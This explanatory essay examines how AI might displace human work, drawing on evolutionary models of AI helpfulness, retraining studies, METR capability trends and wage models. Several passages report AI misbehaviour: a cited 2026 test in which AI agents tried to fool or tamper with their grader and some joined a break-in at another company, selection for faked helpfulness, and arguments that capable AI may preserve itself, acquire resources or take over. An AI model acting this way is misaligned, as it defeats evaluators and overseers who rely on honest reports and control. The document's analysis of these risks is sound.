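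Suppose that systems double in number in each normal cycle, that helping reduces this output by a tenth, and that people repair all the helpful systems after a failure and none of the others. Over 20 cycles with one failure, a family that never helps grows fastest until the failure and then disappears. A family that always helps multiplies by 1.8 in each of the 19 normal cycles and loses nothing in the failure. A family that helps half the time multiplies by 1.9 in each normal cycle and loses half its members in the failure. It finishes about 40 per cent larger than the family that always helps, so natural selection favours a mixture of helping and not helping.

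When people offer repairs but no other rewards, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h/H)/(2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a failure in each cycle, c is the cost of helping, and s is how accurately people tell helpful systems from the rest. The ratio h/H compares AI's capacity to repair itself with people's capacity to repair it. If the formula gives a negative number, the share is zero. The table uses the same costs and failure rate as before.

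| How often people judge correctly | AI's repair capacity as a share of people's | Helpful share favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 95% | 0 | 45% |
| 75% | 0 | 3% |
| 95% | 20% | 24% |
| 95% | 50% | 0 |

AI's dependence on people isn't enough by itself. In the third row, AI can't recover without people, but they repair the wrong systems so often that AI gains little by helping them. In the last row, people judge well, but AI can repair itself well enough to do without them.

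Rewards in normal times can do much more to encourage helpfulness. If people judge correctly 95 per cent of the time and their rewards add at least 11 per cent to a system's normal output, complete helpfulness is favoured in the model. Ordinary customers provide similar rewards when they pay for AI that is useful to them. This works only while they can tell what is good for them and still control enough resources to pay.

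#### When some help is too little

Lo and Zhao then ask how much of AI's activity must be helpful for people to survive. They assume that helpful activity increases the growth of the human population, that all other AI activity reduces it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more common. If helpful activity does twice as much good as the same amount of other activity does harm, and AI's influence can grow without limit, more than a third of AI's activity must be helpful.

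In the fourth row of the table, selection favours only 24 per cent. AI would keep helping people because doing so improves its own growth, but the human population would still shrink towards zero. So finding AI useful today is poor evidence that the relationship is safe in the long run.

In the model, people are safer if AI can't repair itself at all, because it can then greatly reduce their numbers for a time but can't drive them to extinction. As the human population falls, people can repair fewer AI systems, so failures reduce the number of AI systems and the human population recovers.

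Several developments could remove this protection:

- AI systems could invest in repairing themselves. Once this gives more protection for its cost than helping people does, selection switches abruptly from one to the other.
- AI could become so numerous that human help, shared among all the systems, made little difference to any one of them.
- People could stop checking which systems are helpful. Checking takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefits equally, those who leave it to others do better.

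Chance also affects the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that started from the same point and differed only in when failures struck. In all of them, a larger human population could do more repairs. In 52 per cent, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. Early failures could help people by slowing AI's growth.

Governments or companies could instead restrict AI systems that appear unhelpful. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, people misjudge a tenth of the systems, and a restriction favours real helpfulness only if it cuts an offending system's growth by between about 12 and 56 per cent. A smaller cut doesn't make helping worthwhile, and a larger one harms misjudged helpful systems so much that faking helpfulness becomes the better strategy. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 test at OpenAI as a real case of AI working against its evaluators.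 Many of roughly 1,200 AI agents tried to understand, fool or tamper with the system grading them, and about 700 took part in breaking into another company, Hugging Face.

These results depend on the model's stated conditions, and Lo and Zhao warn against reading their thresholds as forecasts. Nobody knows the true costs, failure rates or effects on human population growth. The model also assumes that AI activity that doesn't help people harms them, though much of it might do neither. Companies today choose which systems to copy mainly by what sells, so rewards in normal times probably matter more than repairs after a disaster.

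In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that competition between developers can favour AI systems that preserve themselves and acquire resources. A company that holds back a profitable but less controllable system may lose business to one that doesn't, so commercial selection may not favour people's interests.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that growing reliance on AI could gradually erode human influence over the economy, culture and government, even if no AI system tries to seize power. That would weaken people's ability to reward helpful AI and to protect their land and income by law. Neither work settles how strongly laws and customers could counteract these effects.

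### An AI that acts against people

Lower niche overlap protects a species from competition for resources, but not from being killed or driven out. Brown anoles may have harmed green anoles by eating their young, and sticklebacks that separated from sculpin became more exposed to trout. Similarly, working in jobs that AI doesn't compete for would not protect people from an AI system that acted to remove or control them.

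Such a system might act against people even if its goals had nothing to do with their work, because they could switch it off or because they occupied land it could use for something else. Lo and Zhao cite Stephen Omohundro's (2008) argument that sufficiently capable systems may develop incentives to preserve themselves and gain resources, whatever their goals are.

The wage models leave this possibility out by assuming that markets and property rights continue to work. Byrnes states this assumption openly but thinks it highly dubious, since he mainly expects AGI to take over. Wage levels would hardly matter after a takeover, but without one people would still need an income and enough land and energy to live on.

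## How quickly people would have to shift

Even if AI leaves people some work that pays enough to live on, they have to move into it before their money runs out. A displaced worker is like a species that must adapt before its numbers fall too low. How long the worker has depends on savings, benefits and family, and on how fast AI improves.

### Genes, learning and institutions

People couldn't escape competition from AI by evolving, because a human generation lasts about 25 to 30 years. The finches on Daphne evolved smaller beaks in one generation, but only because most of the birds died. Even if selection on people were that severe, a comparable change would take at least 25 years, and anything that doubles every seven months would double more than 40 times in that period.

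A shift fast enough to matter would have to come from changes people can make within a lifetime. Workers can learn new skills or use their existing ones in another occupation. Employers and customers can create kinds of work that didn't exist before. Governments can pay for training, support people while they look for work, or reserve some jobs for people. Unlike the bluegill, which could already catch its new food, a payroll clerk who wants to become a nurse has to train first.

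### How long people take

The US Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act funds training that ranges from courses in spreadsheets and programming to nursing degrees. A spreadsheet course may take a few weeks, while a nursing degree usually takes two to four years.

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, compared people who took this training with similar people who received only job-search help. They focused mainly on people from occupations with high AI exposure, where AI could do or speed up many of the tasks. Before 2020, training raised these people's earnings by about $1,000 a quarter. By 2022–2024 the gain was $3,000, mainly because people moved into less exposed occupations.

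An earlier version of the study, with data to 2023, found that trainees who left exposed occupations and aimed for other AI-intensive work gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29 per cent less than those who trained for more general work. So far, moving away from AI has paid better than moving towards it, as the niche-shift argument would predict.

These gains probably overstate what the average trainee can expect. In the earlier version, Hyman and colleagues included only people with earnings in each of the three quarters before and after training, so anyone who trained and then found no job is missing. Nine months is also too short to show whether the new job lasted. And since caseworkers helped decide who got training, the trainees may already have been more employable.

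Losing a job can reduce a person's earnings for much longer than it takes to retrain. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews research in which the losses lasted up to 20 years. Displaced workers who moved into jobs requiring more skill took up to seven years to reach the earnings they would otherwise have had, and those who moved into jobs requiring less skill never did. In the United States, displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were also 16 percentage points less likely to find another job than those aged 35 to 44.

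Manning and Aguirre also estimated how well workers in 300 US occupations could cope with losing their jobs. Their index combines savings, age, how easily skills transfer to other work, and how many suitable jobs are nearby. Of the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 23.9 million were in occupations that scored above the median on this index. Another 3.3 million, or 2.5 per cent of the workforce studied, were in highly exposed occupations with a low capacity to adapt, mostly clerical and administrative jobs.

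This is reassuring if AI takes some jobs and leaves most others alone. But when Manning and Aguirre measured how easily skills transfer, they gave more weight to moves into occupations that official forecasts expected to grow. If AI also took over those occupations, workers would be less adaptable than the index suggests. The research on past layoffs has a similar limitation, because most displaced workers could look for jobs in parts of the economy that were still hiring.

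People may also move into work that doesn't exist yet. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) traced new job titles in the United States from 1940 to 2018, linked them to census records and patents, and found that most people now work in specialties introduced during that period.

This is good evidence that new work can replace old work on a large scale, but the change took decades. If new specialties had spread at a steady rate to employ just over half of workers after 78 years, they would have replaced about 1 per cent of the remaining old work each year. At that rate, new work created over three years would employ only about 3 per cent of workers.

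According to *New Frontiers*, new work arrives faster when inventions complement what an occupation produces and more slowly when they automate its tasks. Over the last four decades of the study period, automation reduced demand for labour more than it had before, while the boost from complementary inventions didn't grow. AI might speed up the creation of new work, but it might also do much of that work from the start.

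### How fast AI improves

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress with a "time horizon". This is the length of task that a system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes.

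Measured from 2019, the horizon doubled about every 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. Measured from 2023, it doubled every 131 days, and from 2024, every 89 days. Some of this apparent acceleration comes from a change in the tasks. On METR's previous set, the doubling time from 2024 was 109 days.

Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly closer to four months. A chart by Dror Poleg that includes models up to April 2026 puts METR's fit since 2023 at 129 days, and the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have both estimated about four months. METR also lowered recent models' values by up to 20 per cent in March 2026, but a correction of that size equals only about a month of progress at the fastest of these rates.

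There is more uncertainty about what the horizon means. METR's tasks come mainly from software and research engineering, so the trend may not apply to nursing or plumbing. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. A system that fails half the time may also be of little use to an employer, particularly if somebody has to check everything it does.

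### A three-year course

The table shows how much AI's time horizon would grow while a person retrained, if each trend continued.

| Doubling time | Six-month course | One-year course | Three-year course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold | 35-fold |
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold | 512-fold |
| 89 days | 4.1-fold | 17-fold | about 5,000-fold |

A 35-fold increase from 320 minutes would give a horizon of nearly five working weeks, and a 512-fold increase would give about 16 months of full-time work. If someone began a three-year course for a job whose typical project takes six weeks, AI would be completing half of such projects after about 38 months on the slower trend, just after the course ended, and after about 22 months on the faster one.

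The new job also has to last long enough to repay the training. Suppose a trainee gives up $30,000 in pay and then earns $3,000 more each quarter, the higher of Hyman and colleagues' figures. Recovering the lost pay would take two and a half years. In that time AI's horizon would grow another 20-fold if it doubled every seven months, or 180-fold if it doubled every four.

No one can currently check most of this extrapolation. In May 2026 METR described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its existing tasks. Starting from 320 minutes, a system would reach 16 hours in about 6 months at the four-month rate and about 11 months at the seven-month rate. The 35-fold and 512-fold figures are correct only if the trends continue for years after that, and the trends could slow down or speed up.

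The table is still useful for comparing courses. Even if AI progresses quickly, a worker who can retrain in six months can choose a job knowing roughly what AI will be able to do when they finish, which a worker starting a nursing degree can't.

### Capability and employment

Employers take time to adopt new technology, even after it works. In a US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent over eight months of 2025–2026. At that rate, 6 percentage points a year, half of firms would be using AI in a little under five years. Firms that use AI don't necessarily replace anyone with it.

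The best evidence on jobs so far comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US employees each month through June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, employment at the firms they followed grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

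The time horizon METR measures for AI models grew about 90-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose over much the same period, so a large increase in capability can have little effect on total employment, at least for a few years.

Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Relative to where each group started, employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than in the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that this gap had widened from 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

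AI may not be the main cause. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT was released. A policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford economic research institute, mentions similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain from 2022, which is rather early for AI to have had much influence.

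But interest rates alone don't explain why the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, or why it opened mainly where people use AI to do tasks rather than to help with them. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, though nobody knows how much.

The gap opened mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more, which is a gentler way for an occupation to shrink. If workers are spread evenly over 40-year careers, one in 40 of them retires each year, so an employer that stops hiring can halve its workforce in 20 years without dismissing anyone. Young people choose other careers, and most of those already in the occupation never have to retrain. But if AI cut demand for their work faster than they retired, mid-career workers would have to move too.

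Cutting entry-level jobs may also mean that fewer people later have the experience that now seems to protect older workers. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which is hard to learn from a textbook. AI may be worse at this kind of work because less of it is written down. But people acquire tacit knowledge largely through years of practice in junior jobs.

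### Whether AI would follow people

A niche shift gives a weaker species little relief if its competitor moves the same way. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* raises this problem for human work. Even if there were always some jobs worth giving to people, those jobs might change too quickly for people to keep up.

Some evidence suggests that AI is already spreading into new kinds of work. Hyman and colleagues used two measures of exposure to AI, one developed in 2017 for machine learning and a newer one for large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The older measure was high mainly for occupations with a lot of routine mental work, such as processing forms. The newer one was high for both routine and non-routine mental work. Someone who left form-processing for a job that involved writing reports might therefore have become less exposed to machine learning but still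 been highly exposed to large language models. The measures assess different things, which could explain part of the change, but AI clearly can do more kinds of mental work than it could in 2017.

AI may spread more slowly into physical work, which requires machines as well as software. Firms can copy a new version of a program onto millions of computers within days, but they have to build and maintain every robot. Someone who moves from office work to plumbing may therefore have more time before AI can do their job than the software trend suggests. But if enough people make the same move, competition among them may lower plumbers' wages long before robots can do the work.

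#### A model of adaptation speeds

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population can adapt to a sudden change. The model is about adaptation in general rather than jobs. Each individual chooses between two actions, only one of which succeeds in any generation. The population grows fastest when the share choosing each action matches its chance of success. In the main example, one action's chance of success rises from 40 to 60 per cent, and only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that best suits the new conditions.

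Under natural selection alone, the descendants of that rare type have to take over, and the growth lost through poor adaptation takes about 145 generations to fall to 1 per cent of its starting level. If the other individuals can learn and pass on what they learn, each generation might close a tenth of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour. The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so it falls to 1 per cent of its starting level when the gap falls to about 10 per cent of its starting size. That takes 22 generations, since 0.9²² is about 0.1.

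Lo and Zhao call the fastest process agent-directed evolution. Individuals also generate variants of their behaviour, and an evaluator selects the best one before they learn further. If they generate one variant per generation, it can close up to half the remaining gap, and adaptation takes 6.2 generations. With ten variants, adaptation takes 3.9 generations.

For AI, a "generation" is one cycle of improvement, which can be far shorter than a human generation. Developers can also test many variants at once. In an example Lo and Zhao give, OpenAI said that about 10,000 AI agents had found a proposed solution to a famous mathematical problem in 88 hours.

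People also learn and pass on what they know, so they are not limited to natural selection. If a round of retraining takes three years and closes a tenth of the gap, the 22 rounds in the model would take 66 years. If an AI system's improvement cycle takes four months, its 6.2 rounds would take about two years. Both cycle lengths are assumptions, and good training may close far more than a tenth of the gap. If each round closed nine-tenths, Lo and Zhao's model would need two rounds, or six years.

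In the model, conditions change once and then stay the same, but AI would keep changing the work available to people. Suppose the best work for people moves one step further away in every round of retraining. If people close a tenth of the gap each time, the gap at the start of each round eventually settles at ten steps. If they close half, it settles at two. They never catch up, although a steady gap might be tolerable if the work they can reach still pays. But if every step is bigger than the last, the gap keeps growing.

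Fast search is also only as good as the evaluator that guides it. If the evaluator in Lo and Zhao's model rewards the wrong behaviour, trying more variants brings AI to that behaviour sooner. Developers may therefore find it harder to automate work whose quality is difficult to measure, such as calming a frightened patient or settling a dispute between colleagues. People might have more time in such jobs, unless employers accept a worse result because it is cheaper. Retraining can go wrong in the same way if colleges choose courses based on today's job advertisements and the jobs have gone by the time students finish.

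### Slowing AI or speeding up people

For a given group of trainees, halving the length of a course has the same effect on the table's figures as halving AI's rate of progress. If AI's horizon doubles every four months, it grows 512-fold during a three-year course. Cutting the course to 18 months, or slowing the doubling time to eight months, leaves 4.5 doublings, so the horizon grows about 23-fold.

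People can learn only so much faster. A nurse needs supervised experience with patients, and most people can train full-time only if someone supports them. Money helps displaced workers get by and search longer for a job, but it doesn't necessarily lead to better-paid work. In the studies Manning and Aguirre review, nine extra weeks of unemployment insurance in Austria raised wages in the next job by only 0.5 per cent, and longer benefits in Germany seemed to lower them. Lump-sum payments did more to help people find permanent jobs.

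Transferable skills also help modestly. In another study they cite, workers whose skills were 10 percentage points more transferable had 1 to 4 per cent smaller earnings losses after losing their jobs. None of these measures seems likely to make retraining several times faster.

Slowing AI would give everyone more time, including people who don't yet know they will have to shift. It would also delay whatever benefits AI brings, and competing companies and countries would have to agree to it or accept falling behind. A pause in development wouldn't immediately protect jobs, because most firms have yet to adopt the systems that already exist.

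Lo and Zhao suggest limiting how much AI systems search for their own improvements, or temporarily suspending self-improvement, if the systems change faster than people can check their safety. In their model, a partial limit adds little time. Cutting the number of variants from ten to one lengthens adaptation from 3.9 generations to 6.2, whereas stopping the search entirely lengthens it to 22.

#### Better tools for people

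People could also keep up by working with better tools. A simple model shows how quickly those tools would have to improve. Suppose that an economy makes a single product, either with people using equipment or with machines working alone:

Y = H × Lᵃ × Kᵇ + R × M

Y is total output, L is the number of workers, K is the equipment they use, and M is the machines that work without people. H measures technology that makes people more productive, and R measures technology that makes the machines in M more productive. The exponents a and b add up to 1, and are commonly set to two-thirds and one-third.

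Owners can put their money into equipment for workers or into independent machines, and they choose whichever earns more. When R rises, they shift money to the machines until both uses earn the same again. Each worker then has less equipment and produces less, which lowers the wage. If H grows at a rate h and R at a rate r, the wage grows at:

(h − b × r) / a

Wages therefore hold steady when h equals b × r. If b is one-third, technology that helps people has to improve at least a third as fast as technology that replaces them. If r is 10 per cent a year, h has to be about 3.3 per cent. If h is 2 per cent, wages fall by 2 per cent a year and halve in about 35 years. If h is 1 per cent, they fall by 3.5 per cent a year and halve in about 20 years.

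The fraction b depends on how much equipment the work needs. For work that needs very little, such as writing poems, b might be only a tenth. Wages would then hold steady if h were 1 per cent, and grow by about 1.1 per cent a year if h were 2 per cent.

With b at one-third, each extra percentage point of growth in H helps wages as much as slowing R by three points. In this model, research that improves people's tools is very effective. But the formula leaves out land, the time people need to learn the new tools, and any difference between human and machine products. Nobody has measured H and R separately for AI, so we don't know whether the condition currently holds.

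In the model, the effect of a slowdown also depends on which technology it slows. Suppose r is 10 per cent and h is 2 per cent. If governments could slow only the automating technology, to 5 per cent, wages would rise by about 0.5 per cent a year instead of falling by 2 per cent. If the same policy also halved h, wages would still fall, by 1 per cent a year, though people would have twice as long to adjust. Separating the two kinds of technology would be difficult, because a firm can use the same AI system to help a junior accountant or to avoid hiring one.
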